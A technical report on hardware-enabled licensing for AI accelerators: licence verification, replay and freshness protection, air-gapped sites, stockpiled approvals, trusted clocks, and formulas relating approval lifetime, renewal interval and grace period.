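1. On start-up, the chip checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware and that the version is not too old.
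2. It looks in its permanent memory for an unused licence. The device ID must match, the licence ID must be larger than any used before, the allowance must be reasonable (a negative number fails, for example), and the signature must match the regulator's public key.
3. If it finds no such licence, it sends an error message asking for one and refuses to compute.
4. If it finds one, it records the licence ID as used, adds the allowance to its meter and begins normal operation.
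5. It subtracts clock cycles from the meter as it runs. When the meter reaches zero, it halts and returns to step 2.

Ideally the owner could load several licences in advance, so the chip could go straight from one to the next. A guard processor could follow the same steps for session keys, and erase the keys whenever it found no valid licence in step 2.

In step 4, the chip records the licence before it grants the allowance. If the power fails between the two, the owner loses that licence. In the reverse order, the licence would still count as unused after the power cut, and the chip could accept it again.

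The record of used licences is the hardest part to protect. An owner can rewrite ordinary flash memory from outside the chip. Signing the record would stop the owner from simply editing it, but not from restoring an older record with a valid signature. Petrie therefore suggests eFuses, one-way switches that many chips already use to store the minimum firmware version. The chip would permanently change one fuse for each licence used, so nobody could lower the count.

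A chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If each licence uses one fuse, a chip with 100 fuses and weekly licences would run out in less than two years. For the fuses to last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days. Restarts use up fuses faster, because the chip loses its remaining allowance when it powers off and needs a new licence when it comes back on. A chip with 100 fuses could therefore start up at most 100 times.

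The chip could avoid this waste by saving the meter reading, but flash memory is too slow to record every cycle and wears out with frequent writing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests saving the count about once an hour. A capacitor would supply enough energy to save the latest value if the power failed.

Two hardware features are essential to Petrie's design: firmware verification with rollback protection, and permanent memory that an attacker cannot easily modify. A chip without such memory could instead request a new licence at every start-up. He gives medium importance to attestation (signed reports of the chip's own state), duplicate meters, and packaging that reveals or resists tampering. NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 describes a security chip that checks the GPU's firmware and prevents rollback. Petrie infers that the H100 has both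 essential features, although he could not tell how much secure memory was free.

He also goes through the ways in which someone might misuse the scheme:

| Misuse | Defence |
|---|---|
| Altered or outdated firmware | Manufacturer's signature, and a minimum version that can only rise |
| Reuse of a licence | Permanent record of used licence IDs, or a random request for each licence |
| One licence on many chips | Unique device ID that is hard to change |
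| Tampering with the meter | Several meters; if they disagree, the chip discards its remaining allowance |
| Avoiding the usage check | Checks tied to operations that are frequent and hard to disable |
| Disabling the halt | Depends on the chip |
| Theft of the regulator's private key | Signatures from several regulators |
| Stockpiling of licences | Signed evidence that the chip has used earlier ones |

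Petrie has no general defence against someone disabling the halt, because any defence depends on how each manufacturer builds the halt mechanism. An interlock that passes no data without a key has an advantage, because an attacker has to obtain a working key instead of suppressing a stop command. A scheme that relies on firmware alone also remains open to physical attacks. Petrie accepts this because such attacks might require expensive equipment and be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

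### Designs since 2024

Petrie estimated that engineers could produce a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and that chips could be running it within a year. Progress has been slower, and in April 2026 Ansari still placed on-chip metering, which any use-based licence depends on, in the category "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The H100 already counts its arithmetic operations, instructions and data transfers, but its designers meant these counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware. Ansari thinks the counters could serve for domestic regulation of cooperative cloud providers, but considers them the weakest option against an adversary.

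The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites as a precedent. Customers buy licences that unlock certain functions of a chip, which shows that a manufacturer can tie functions to a licence. But Intel On Demand is a way of selling features, and a regulator would need much stronger protection against the chip's owner.

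*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes offline licensing much as the 2024 proposals did, as a requirement that chips hold time-limited licences and renew them periodically with the governing authority. It also describes the companion Fixed Set scheme, which would block the communication between separate groups of chips that distributed training depends on.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* moves Petrie's licence check from firmware to hardware and gives each of a chip's thousands of security blocks its own check. A block generates a 128-bit random number, called a nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to the approver. The approver signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce, so the block doesn't need a record of used licences. The block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance.

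An old licence would work again only if a block happened to generate the same nonce twice. To estimate the chance of this, take a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, and suppose that every block receives two licences a day for five years. That makes about 3.65 × 10¹³ licences. There are 2¹²⁸, or 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches any earlier licence is about 10⁻²⁵. (Petrie's printed calculation has 1,000 blocks per chip, but his total fits 10,000.)

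He suggests including several types of block in each chip, so that a single flaw could not unlock all of them. One type uses no random numbers, because they are hard for an outsider to verify. Instead, it combines its own ID with a count of the licences it has used. It records the count in antifuses, and daily licences over five years would take about 2,000 of them. The antifuses need a high-voltage supply from outside the block, which an attacker might disable, so the block should confirm that the antifuse has changed before granting the allowance.

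Another type uses no cryptography. The block and the approver share 10,000 secret bits. At each renewal, the block randomly picks 50 positions, and the licence must contain the bits at those positions, so each licence reveals part of the secret. Petrie assumes monthly renewals and about 100 licences over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half the total. Someone who had collected all of these licences would know about 25 of the next 50 bits and have to guess the rest, which could take around 2²⁵ (34 million) attempts. With a one-second delay per attempt, this would take about a year.

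### How a guard processor recognises an old approval

A signature shows who issued an approval but not when, and it is still valid years later. The guard processor therefore needs another way to reject a replay, which is an old approval presented again. The same problem arises when a device sends a signed report of its own state to a remote verifier. *RATS Arch & Terms* (Birkholz, 2023) lists three ways to show that such a report is fresh: synchronised clocks, nonces, and "epoch IDs", which are labels for successive periods. The licensing designs use an expiry date, a rising serial number or a reply to a random challenge.

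If an approval has an expiry date, the guard processor only has to compare that date with its own clock. It does not need a record of past approvals, because loading an approval valid until 1 June a second time gives the operator nothing extra. By contrast, loading an approval for another 10¹⁵ cycles twice would double the allowance. The weakness of an expiry date is that an operator who can set the clock back can make expired approvals valid again.

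A rising serial number requires no clock. The guard processor has to store the highest number it has accepted, in memory that nobody can restore to an earlier state. This prevents the same approval from being used twice, but it doesn't show how old an approval is. The device will accept an approval signed three years ago if it has never used that approval or a later one.

In the third method, the guard processor sends out a random number and accepts only an approval that contains it. No approver could have signed that approval before the number existed, so the approval must be newer than the request. The guard processor needs a reliable random number generator and has to store the number until the reply arrives. It doesn't need a clock for this check, or a permanent record of earlier approvals. But a message has to leave the site for every renewal.

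| Proof of freshness | What the device must store or rely on | Must a message leave the site? | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | A clock that the operator cannot set back | No | Use after the date |
| Rising serial number | The highest number accepted, in memory that cannot return to an earlier state | No | A second use of the same approval |
| Reply to a random challenge | A random number generator, and the challenge until the reply arrives | Yes, for each renewal | Any approval signed before the challenge |

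A fresh approval still has to expire. A dated approval already has a limit, but a numbered approval or a reply to a challenge must also include one, which the guard processor enforces with a clock or a usage meter. An approval can also combine these methods. If it has both a date and a serial number, an operator who sets the clock back still cannot reload an approval that the device has already used.

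A challenge does not by itself identify the device that sent it. In Petrie's main design for embedded blocks, a licence depends only on the nonce, and the blocks have no private key to sign a request, so the approver cannot tell which chip the nonce came from. An owner with permission for 1,000 chips could submit nonces from other chips instead, although the total number in use would stay the same as long as the approver counted the licences. A guard processor has a private key, so it could sign the challenge together with its device ID.

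### Sites with no internet connection

An air-gapped site has no outside network connection, usually to protect secrets such as model weights or military data. Under Petrie's 2024 design, the owner of such a site collects the device IDs and sends them to the regulator, if necessary by email from a computer elsewhere. The regulator signs licences for those devices, and the owner carries the licences in on a drive. Device IDs do not change, so the regulator can use one list for many renewals. After the list is sent, data only has to travel into the site, unless the regulator asks for evidence of use.

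If the devices use random challenges, data has to cross the boundary twice for every renewal. Suppose a courier takes two days in each direction. Staff would have to collect the challenges at least four days, plus the approver's response time, before the approvals expired. The guard processors would have to store their challenges until the replies arrived. If a power cut erased a challenge while the courier was away, the reply would be useless and staff would have to start the exchange again.

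The amount of data is small if each accelerator has a single guard processor. A 128-bit challenge is 16 bytes, so 1,000 accelerators would produce 16 kilobytes, plus their IDs and signatures. Embedded blocks would produce much more. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of nonces, and 10,000 blocks with 16 bytes each would produce 160 kilobytes per chip, or 160 megabytes for a site with 1,000 accelerators.

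Petrie acknowledges that operators of air-gapped data centres may worry about secrets leaking out with the nonces. The worry is reasonable, because random numbers look the same as encrypted data, so a security officer inspecting an outgoing file could not tell whether it contained part of a model. Operators could limit the size of each file, but they would still have to trust the devices that generated the numbers.

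Some air-gapped sites have a data diode, a connection that physically carries data in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Petrie and Aarne suggest using inward-facing diodes to deliver frequent licences without burdening the operator or risking a leak along the same path. Approvals with dates or serial numbers suit diodes because the approver can prepare them without hearing from the device. The approver will not know whether a file has arrived, but can send it several times. Extra copies do no harm, since a numbered approval works only once and a dated one ends on the same day however many times it arrives.

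A challenge cannot get out through a diode that only lets data in, so the approver never receives the number that the reply must contain. A courier could carry the challenges out while the replies came in through the diode, but data would then leave the site at every renewal, which the diode was meant to make unnecessary.

A diode could also carry signals that mark the passage of time. *Epoch Markers* (Fossati, Pan and Bormann, 2025), a draft internet standard, proposes a format for these signals. A dedicated system called the "Epoch Bell" distributes markers like the ticks of a clock, and each new marker begins a period shared by everyone who receives it. Recipients need no clock of their own. The July 2026 version (*Epoch Markers*, 2026) is still a draft.

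A guard processor could use such markers to reject approvals from earlier periods, but not to enforce a deadline, because the operator controls the receiving end of the diode and can block the markers. The guard processor would then stay in the old period, where the old approval is still valid. Blocking only the new approvals would let the old one lapse.

A site that is out of contact for months, such as a remote research station, needs all its approvals in advance. For six months, the approver could issue one long approval or 26 weekly ones. The weekly ones give the approver no more control, because nobody can withdraw a file that is already at the site. If they limit only the amount of use, the site can also save them during quiet periods and use them later. Giving each approval a start date and an end date could prevent this, provided that the guard processor has a reliable clock.

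Approvals issued this far ahead also weaken the firmware rule, because they cannot require a version that does not exist yet. If someone discovers a flaw in the second month, the flawed version will still satisfy the remaining approvals, and the site can keep running it until those approvals are used up.

Random challenges would not solve the problem. Before the site lost contact, the guard processors could generate and store 26 challenges, and the approver could answer them all at once. But by the last week, the answer would be six months old and would prove no more than a numbered approval of the same age.

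### Stockpiled approvals

Stockpiling means saving valid approvals instead of using them, so that a chip can keep running after the approver stops issuing new ones. It requires no forgery or tampering. Suppose a regulator automatically issues a licence for 10¹⁵ cycles every week, and the owner runs the chip only half the time. After a year, the chip has used about 26 licences and the owner has 26 left. If the regulator then stops all renewals in an emergency, the chip can run continuously for almost six more months.

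Petrie proposes that regulators could demand evidence that a chip has used its existing licences before they issue more. The chip would report its device ID and the highest licence ID it had used, signed with a private key that the owner cannot read. If the regulator had issued licences up to number 52 and the report showed number 26, it would issue no more until the chip had caught up. Petrie and Aarne suggest similar usage reports for guard processors that count cycles.

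An old report of this kind does not help the owner. The highest number used can only rise, so an outdated report makes the stockpile look larger than it is, and the regulator does not need a random challenge to check that the report is new. Unused licences for a broken chip are not a problem, because no other device will accept them.

The regulator could set a maximum of, say, two unused licences per chip. If renewals stopped, an owner could then finish the current licence and use two more, which would allow less than three weeks of continuous running. As with a data limit on a key, though, an owner who ran the chip only one day a week could make the same licences last for months. If a guard processor accepts renewals early, it also needs a limit on its total allowance, or the owner could load every licence stockpiled on the drive at once.

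These reports have to leave the site, so they can't be used where the only connection is a diode that lets data in but not out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points to a real-time clock as another remedy. With a clock, the approver can give each licence a date after which the chip will no longer activate it, so unused licences expire without any report. But this gives the chip's owner a strong incentive to slow or stop the clock.

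## How a guard processor can know that time has passed

An ordinary computer's operating system gets the date from a time server on the network, and the owner of a data centre controls both. If the guard processor got the date from the host computer, the owner could supply last month's date and keep using an expired approval. The owner also controls the electricity supply and the room temperature, which slightly affects the speed of a quartz clock.

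Cloud customers have a similar problem with secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor whose contents even the operating system cannot read or change. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025) point out in *TriHaRd* that this protection does not cover the enclave's source of time. A hostile operating system can pause an enclave, alter the processor's time counter during the pause, and delay or drop messages from a time server. As a result, expired credentials may continue to work.

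### Elapsed time, calendar time and amount of use

An approval that lasts 90 days from acceptance needs elapsed time, which is the time since a particular event. An approval that ends on 1 June needs calendar time, the date and hour that everyone shares. An allowance based on the amount of use, such as 10¹⁵ clock cycles, needs only a count.

The three agree only while the accelerator runs continuously at a constant speed. If an owner switches it on for eight hours a day, a timer that stops when the power is off will count only 30 days in 90 calendar days, and a 90-day approval will last 270 calendar days.

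*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licences limited by time or by number of operations, and presents them as a controllable pause button for AI development. Under a time limit, the approver knows when the last accelerator will stop, whereas a quota fixes only how much more computing can happen. At full speed, an H100 could do about 1.2 × 10²¹ eight-bit operations on an allowance of 10¹⁵ cycles. With that allowance each, 16,000 H100s could do about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which the owner could use next week or save for next year.

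### Which clock errors are dangerous

The theory of time-limited permissions comes from file servers. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes workstations that keep local copies of files from a central server. The server gives a workstation a lease of, for example, 10 seconds, during which nobody may change the file unless the workstation agrees. If the workstation crashes or loses its connection, the server waits for the lease to run out and then allows the change. A time-limited approval also ends without any contact.

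Each side measures the lease with its own clock, and Gray and Cheriton showed that only two of the four possible errors are unsafe:

| Clock | If it runs fast | If it runs slow |
|---|---|---|
| Server, which grants the lease | Unsafe: it allows a change while the lease is still running | Safe: it waits longer than necessary |
| Workstation, which holds the lease | Safe: it stops using the lease early | Unsafe: it continues after the lease has ended |

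If the guard processor's clock is slow, the accelerator can keep running after its approval should have ended, which is a problem for the approver, while a fast clock hurts the owner by cutting the accelerator off early. The approver's own clock matters when something else has to wait for an approval to end. Suppose a treaty limits the number of active accelerators, and an owner wants to transfer an approval from an old device to a new one. If the approver's clock is fast, it may approve the new device while the old one is still running.

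The two clocks do not have to show the same time. Gray and Cheriton found that it is enough to know the maximum rate at which they drift, provided that the server states the lease as a duration. The workstation then shortens the lease to allow for the message's journey:

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε)

Here t_s is the duration the server granted, t_c is the time that remains for the workstation, m_prop is the message's travel time, m_proc is the time to process it at each end, and ε allows for differences between the clocks.

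An approval can cross a local network in milliseconds, but it may also spend months on a drive in the owner's desk, so the guard processor can't safely account for delivery time by subtracting a fixed amount from the approval period. If the approval answers a random challenge, however, the guard processor can start its stopwatch when it creates the challenge. The approver can only sign the reply after that, so a 90-day approval will end no later than 90 days after the signature, apart from clock drift. Any delay shortens the owner's usable time, so a courier who takes four days for the round trip leaves the owner with 86 days.

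Ordinary clock drift matters little. A clock that errs by 20 parts per million drifts by about 156 seconds in 90 days (90 × 86,400 × 20 × 10⁻⁶). Even at 200 parts per million, the error would be about 26 minutes.

The limit on clock drift has to hold even when someone is trying to break it, because an owner who profits from a slow clock has a reason to make it fail. Gray and Cheriton excluded clock failures from their guarantee and argued that such failures are much less common than crashes or network faults. Their argument is reasonable only for accidental failures.

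### Four sources of time

A guard processor could use a clock with its own battery, count clock cycles, obtain signed time from outside, or discard its approval each time it powers off and request a new one. The table shows what happens to each method under four conditions.

| Method | Power cut | Dead battery | Delayed messages | Long storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery-backed clock | Clock keeps running | Guard processor loses the date | No effect on the clock | Clock runs until the battery is empty |
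| Cycle counter | Unsaved part of the count disappears | No battery needed | A late approval still gives its full allowance | A saved allowance remains intact |
| Signed time | Guard processor must ask for the time again | No battery needed | Clock may end up slow or fast | Guard processor learns the date once it is back in contact |
| Approval forgotten at power-off | Accelerator needs a new approval | No battery needed | Restart takes longer | Accelerator needs a new approval |

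### A clock inside the enclosure

A battery-backed clock consists of a quartz oscillator and a counter that keep running when the mains power is off. It is the only one of the four that can keep track of the date through a power cut or a year in a warehouse without an outside message. The battery that powers the enclosure's tamper sensors could also run the clock.

The manufacturer can set the clock before sealing the enclosure. After that, the owner must not be able to set it back. Setting it forward is harmless if approvals have only an end date, but would activate them early if they also have a start date.

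When the battery dies, the clock stops. If it restarted from its last saved date, the time it was stopped would be added to any approval that was still valid. The guard processor therefore has to detect the interruption. It could keep a random value in battery-powered memory and a copy in permanent memory. If the two differ at start-up, the clock has lost power and the date is unknown. The guard processor should then not rely on any end date until it receives an answer to a fresh challenge.

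A dead battery also leaves the tamper sensors without power, so the guard processor can't rule out that someone opened the enclosure while the battery was dead. If it treated every dead battery as a break-in, it would permanently disable accelerators that had only been in storage too long. If it ignored the loss of power, an attacker could wait for the battery to run down and then open the enclosure undetected. As a compromise, it could keep the accelerator locked until an inspector has examined the enclosure.

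Petrie and Aarne allow the battery to be inside or outside the enclosure. A battery outside is easier to replace, but the owner can disconnect it at any time. The owner can't reach one inside, but its life limits how long the accelerator can stay in storage.

An owner could also try to slow the oscillator by changing its temperature or supply voltage. Petrie and Aarne propose sensors for temperature, rapid temperature changes and voltage glitches as part of the tamper-responsive enclosure. Even a tenfold increase in ordinary drift adds less than half an hour to a 90-day approval, so the designers should worry more about the oscillator stopping or being replaced. A second oscillator of a different type would help reveal either problem.

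### Counting clock cycles

A cycle counter doesn't need a battery or the date, but the time it measures depends on the clock speed. A licence for 10¹⁵ cycles, the amount in Petrie's example, lasts about 6.8 days at 1.7 billion cycles per second. It lasts 13.6 days at half that speed, 116 days at 100 million cycles per second, and indefinitely if the cycles stop.

Slowing the chip gives the owner no extra cycles, but it lets the owner choose when to use the available ones. The owner can therefore save up use within an approval that the chip has already accepted, whereas the stockpiles described earlier consist of unused approval files.

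The chip in Petrie's 2024 design loses its remaining allowance when it is powered off, so an owner who wanted to save the allowance would have to keep the chip powered and nearly idle. Storing the count in secure memory would spare honest owners this loss, but it would also make saving up easier, because the allowance would last even if the chip sat unpowered for years.

In Petrie's 2025 design, the security blocks' allowance falls only when they perform an operation, so an owner can also save up use. The authorisation does not expire while a chip is powered but idle. An allowance meant to last for days will last that long only under the load the approver assumed.

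The guard processor could instead count the ticks of its own oscillator, which runs at the same speed whatever the accelerator is doing. Intel's processors have such a counter. According to Bettinger and colleagues, it rises at a fixed rate regardless of the speed of the cores, so software can use it as a clock. A counter like this in the guard processor would prevent an owner from making an approval last longer by slowing or idling the accelerator, but it would stop whenever the owner switched off the power.

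### The clock of a Trusted Platform Module

Many computers already contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security processor with a clock that stops when the power is off. A TPM stores keys and can make their use depend on conditions such as a time limit. Petrie and Aarne mention TPMs among the existing designs that might meet at least a minimal version of their requirements for a guard processor.

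The *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), an industry specification from the Trusted Computing Group, defines several measures of time for a trusted platform module (TPM). "Time" is the time since the TPM last powered on, and the reference code in Android sets it to zero at each start. "Clock" is a running total in milliseconds that carries over across restarts, and software can set it forward but not back. One counter records how often the TPM has started afresh, and another records events such as waking from suspension, during which time may also have gone uncounted.

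The TPM's Clock value does not advance while the TPM is off. TCG expects software to add the missing time after each start. This works in a company whose administrators want the right time, but the owner of an accelerator could skip this step.

Clock can lose even time that it counted while the TPM was on. The TPM keeps the current value in ordinary memory and copies it to permanent memory at intervals, for example every 2¹² milliseconds (about four seconds). If the power fails between copies, Clock restarts from the last copied value and repeats part of the interval. A flag called "Safe" indicates whether this may have happened. TCG acknowledges that an adversary could effectively stop Clock by repeatedly running the TPM for a short time and abruptly cutting the power. The adversary cannot recover a time-limited key that has expired, but a key that has not yet expired might never do so.

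If the guard processor copies its count of elapsed time to permanent memory every four seconds, an owner who cuts the power can repeat only about four seconds of the approval, which is too short for useful AI work. But this means about 21,000 writes a day, which can wear out the memory. Saving the count hourly, as researchers have suggested for usage counts, would let the owner repeat up to an hour, which is long enough to matter. To prevent this, the guard processor could record the next hour as already spent before it loads any link keys. A sudden power cut would then shorten the approval by up to an hour instead of extending it.

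As a second defence, TCG suggests limiting both time and restarts, such as by allowing access for 20 minutes or two reboots. A limit on cycles could strengthen a dated approval in the same way. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, an accelerator completes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ cycles in 90 days. If a 90-day approval also ended after that many cycles, an owner who stopped the clock would get at most 90 days' worth of work. An honest owner would never reach the limit early if the approver calculated it from the chip's highest speed.

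Other features of the TPM clock are unsuitable for a guard processor. The specification lets Clock run up to 15% faster or slower than real time. At 15% slow, a 90-day approval would last almost 106 days. Someone with the owner's password can also adjust the rate, and in the worst case the two errors multiply (1.15² ≈ 1.32). With a clock 32% slow, the approval would last about 132 days. Clock also returns to zero when the TPM gets a new owner. TCG can accept this because many of the keys tied to Clock disappear at the same time, but on a stolen or resold accelerator the reset could restart the approval period.

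These details come from revision 1.59 of the specification, but SEALSQ's *QVault TPM 185 Technical Datasheet* (2026) describes a new chip that follows revision 1.85. A device can comply with the TPM interface without having a clock. Trusted Firmware's *TPM 2.0 service* (2025), a software TPM for Arm processors, uses a counter instead of a hardware clock, and the counter rises by one each time a program asks for the time. The owner of such a device could delay a deadline by requesting the time less often.

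### Signed time from outside

A time server can sign the current time in reply to a random challenge, just as an approver can sign an approval. The guard processor still has to work out how long the reply took to arrive.

The Network Time Protocol (NTP), which most computers use to set their clocks, estimates this from four readings. The client sends its request at T₁ and receives the reply at T₄ by its own clock, while the server receives the request at T₂ and replies at T₃ by the server's clock. The client corrects its clock by

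θ = (T₂ − T₁ + T₃ − T₄) / 2

The formula assumes that the request and the reply take equally long to arrive. Suppose the guard processor's clock is right and the processor sends a request at 12:00. The server replies at once, but the owner holds the reply until 14:00. The formula gives θ = (0 − 2) / 2 = −1 hour, so the guard processor sets its clock back to 13:00.

A guard processor could apply the lease theory and err toward ending approvals early, by setting its clock to the latest time it could be. The server cannot have signed its reply before the guard processor sent the request, so the correct time on arrival is at most T₃ + (T₄ − T₁). In the example, this is 12:00 plus two hours, which gives the correct time of 14:00. If the owner had delayed the request instead of the reply, the server would have signed 14:00 and the guard processor would have set its clock to 16:00. Delaying messages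 could therefore make the clock fast but never slow. The guard processor needs a trustworthy stopwatch to time the wait, and must discard the request if it loses power.

This also works without a network, although less precisely. If a courier needs four days for the round trip, the guard processor's clock could be up to four days ahead. That may be acceptable for a 90-day approval but would make a weekly one nearly useless. Signed time sent over a one-way data link contains no random number from the device, so it shows only that the date is at least as late as the one in the message.

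*Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) describes a protocol for obtaining approximate time securely. The protocol is meant to set the clocks of devices that have no estimate of the current time, and to give them a standard format for reporting time servers whose times conflict. The March 2026 draft has experimental status and has gone to the RFC Editor, which prepares internet standards documents for publication. An accelerator with a dead battery is one such device, and approximate time is enough for it because its approvals last for days or months.

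The reports of contradictions matter because a false time could be as damaging as a false approval. If a server signed a date in 2040, every guard processor that accepted it would treat its approval as expired, and a clock that only moves forward could not correct itself. *Roughtime*, an earlier draft by Malhotra, Langley and colleagues (2022), aimed for cryptographic proof that a server had given the wrong time. One way to get this proof is to make the random number in each request a digest of the previous server's reply. The second server must then have signed after the first. If its signed time is clearly earlier, at least one of the two times is wrong, and anyone can verify this from the signed replies.

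The owner can block signed time, as with epoch markers. If the guard processor shut down whenever signed time failed to arrive, the time server would in effect become another approver. Putting the signing date in every approval is simpler. Each time the guard processor accepted a renewal, it would set its clock to at least that date, which would correct a slow clock without a separate service. Gray and Cheriton recommended something similar, because timestamps in lease messages quickly reveal a faulty clock.

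### Clocks that check one another

Between messages from outside, several devices can compare their clocks. *Triad* (2023) introduced a protocol in which a group of enclaves keeps track of time continuously even if the operating system interrupts some of them. After an interruption, an enclave requests the time from another member, or from a time server if no member can provide it.

*An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) showed that an attacker could distort an enclave's measurement of its own clock speed by delaying selected messages. The error could then spread, because members adopt the highest time in the group, so one fast clock moves the others forward. In accelerators, one compromised guard processor could use this to make its neighbours' approvals expire early.

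Bettinger and colleagues designed TriHaRd to close these gaps. Each enclave measures its clock speed against a time server over a long interval, such as 100 seconds, so that a short delay has little effect. It then checks the time about once a minute and tolerates a drift of 15 parts per million, which is 960 microseconds over 64 seconds. Between these checks, it compares its clock with those of the other enclaves but never adjusts its clock to match theirs. An enclave that fails a check does not give out the time. In experiments, TriHaRd mitigated the known attacks on Triad.

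Bettinger and colleagues assume that the attacker wants the service to stay available, so the refusal works as a deterrent. This assumption also fits an owner who wants to keep an accelerator running. Their other main assumption, that honest parties control most of the machines, fits less well. TriHaRd tolerates f hostile machines in a group of 2f + 1, but in a data centre one owner controls all the machines and can delay all their messages in the same way. Comparisons between neighbours would be more useful if each guard processor had its own oscillator inside an enclosure, because the owner would have to slow all the oscillators equally.

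Another protocol, T3E, gets its time from a TPM and limits how many times a program in an enclave can use each timestamp. When the uses run out, the program stops until a new timestamp arrives, so an attacker who delays timestamps also slows the program. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* explains that the limit is hard to set because the right number depends on the program, its workload and the hardware. A cycle limit on an approval avoids most of this difficulty, since an accelerator's maximum speed is known in advance.

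### When the sources disagree

A guard processor with several sources of time needs rules for when they conflict. Petrie and Aarne give none, so the rules below are reconstructed from the lease theory and the research on enclaves.

| What the guard processor finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Signed time is slightly ahead of its own clock | Move the clock forward |
| Signed time is behind its own clock | Leave the clock as it is |
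| Signed time is far ahead of its own clock | Ask for confirmation from other signers before moving the clock |
| Its own oscillators differ by more than normal drift | Use the faster one and request a new approval |
| The battery-backed clock has lost the date | Ignore end dates, send a challenge and measure elapsed time from there |

The second rule prevents an owner from setting the clock back with an old message, but it also means a clock that jumps ahead by mistake stays ahead. If the clock is a year fast, the guard processor will reject every approval that ends within the next year, even one the approver signed that morning. An honest owner needs a way to correct this. Several approvers could jointly sign a correction in reply to a fresh challenge, so that the owner could neither forge the correction nor reuse it.

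Under the third rule, the guard processor keeps using its old clock while it waits for confirmation. This is a disadvantage for the approver, because an owner could try to prolong the wait by blocking the other signers. The wait therefore needs its own short limit, after which the guard processor stops using the current approval and sends a challenge.

A stricter rule, used in Petrie's 2024 design, would discard the remaining allowance when the oscillators disagree, so that an attacker could not tamper with them repeatedly without penalty. An honest owner whose oscillator fails would lose less than a week of allowance under weekly licences, but could lose almost 90 days under a 90-day approval. Three oscillators would make such losses less likely, since the guard processor could ignore one that disagreed with the other two and discard the allowance only if all three differed.

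### Forgetting the approval at power-off

The guard processor can avoid most of these conflicts if it never measures time across a power cut. Like Petrie's security blocks, it would start with no allowance and stay locked until an approver answered a new challenge.

A guard processor that works this way needs only a timer. It starts the timer when it creates the challenge and erases the link keys when the permitted time runs out. Losing power erases both the approval and the keys, so the owner gains nothing by switching the accelerator off. An accelerator that has spent three years in a warehouse is locked when it comes out, whether or not its battery still works. Suspending the chip must also erase the approval and the keys, unless the timer keeps running while the rest of the chip sleeps.

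The drawback of this simpler method is that every restart requires new approvals. After a brief power cut, a connected data centre has to obtain them for all its accelerators at once, and an air-gapped site has to send out a courier and wait. A battery-backed clock would let the same accelerators resume under their existing approvals. A guard processor can combine the two methods by using the battery-backed clock and requesting a new approval only when the clock has lost power or failed a check.

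## Approval lifetimes, grace periods and fallback modes

A guard processor with a trustworthy clock can enforce any deadline, so the approver has to choose one. A short deadline lets the approver stop an accelerator soon after deciding to. But a network fault or a late courier will then stop honest owners' accelerators as well, because the guard processor cannot distinguish a refusal from a breakdown when no new approval arrives in either case.

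### Enforcement delay and outage tolerance

Three durations define the schedule. The lifetime L is how long an approval lasts. The renewal interval R is the time between renewals. The grace period G is a fixed time after an approval expires during which the accelerator can keep running, fully or with limits.

Suppose that each renewal restarts the full lifetime, and that the approver decides to withhold all further renewals. In the worst case for the approver, the accelerator accepted a renewal moments earlier. It can then use up the whole lifetime and the grace period:

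enforcement delay = L + G

Now suppose that the approver is willing to renew but the renewal service breaks down. In the worst case for the owner, this happens just before a renewal is due, when the current approval is already R days old. The accelerator keeps running for the time that is left:

outage tolerance = L − R + G

With a 30-day lifetime, a renewal every 20 days and a 7-day grace period, the approver may have to wait 37 days for the accelerator to stop, but the owner can only count on surviving a 17-day outage. The table shows the effect of changing only the renewal interval.

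| Renewal interval | Worst enforcement delay | Guaranteed outage tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 37 days | 7 days |
| 20 days | 37 days | 17 days |
| 7 days | 37 days | 30 days |
| 1 day | 37 days | 36 days |

Renewing more often raises the tolerance without lengthening the delay. The delay always exceeds the tolerance by R, so a small R makes the two almost equal. If an accelerator can run for 36 days without hearing from the approver, its owner can also keep running it for those 36 days after a refusal.

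An approver can work backwards from this. If every accelerator must stop within 14 days of a decision, and honest owners need to survive a 10-day outage, then L + G is 14 days and renewals must happen at least every 4 days.

The 37 days in the example are the longest possible wait. If the accelerators in a cluster renew on different days, about a twentieth of them will lapse each day between day 17 and day 37. A training job that needs all of them will stop on day 17 unless the owner regroups the rest.

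Daily renewal is easy for a data centre with a network connection, but an air-gapped site that relies on couriers cannot do it. The courier's journey also reduces the tolerance if the approval's lifetime starts when the device creates a random challenge. A four-day round trip would cut the tolerance in the example from 17 days to 13.

Frequent renewals give the approver more chances to check on the owner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests tying renewal to a chip's reports of its activity, location or compliance with other limits. If approvals limit operations instead of time, the two formulas each give a number of operations.

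### Stored approvals and added terms

Both formulas assume the owner has no approvals in reserve. If the owner has k unused approvals, and the lifetime of each starts when the device accepts it, the delay and the tolerance both rise by k × L. With two in reserve, the delay in the example grows from 37 days to 97, and the tolerance from 17 days to 77. If the approvals have fixed end dates instead, the delay ends one grace period after the latest of those dates.

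The way a device counts a renewal can have an even larger effect. Many subscriptions let a customer who renews early keep the remaining days, by adding the new term to the old expiry date. If approvals worked this way, an owner who renewed a 30-day approval every 20 days would gain 10 days each time. Just after the nth renewal, the time left would be

L + n(L − R)

After 18 renewals, or about a year, the accelerator would have 210 days left, and the enforcement delay would be 217 days. More frequent renewals, which are harmless when each one restarts the lifetime, would lengthen the delay much further. An owner who renewed daily would have 30 + 365 × 29 = 10,615 days (about 29 years) left after a year.

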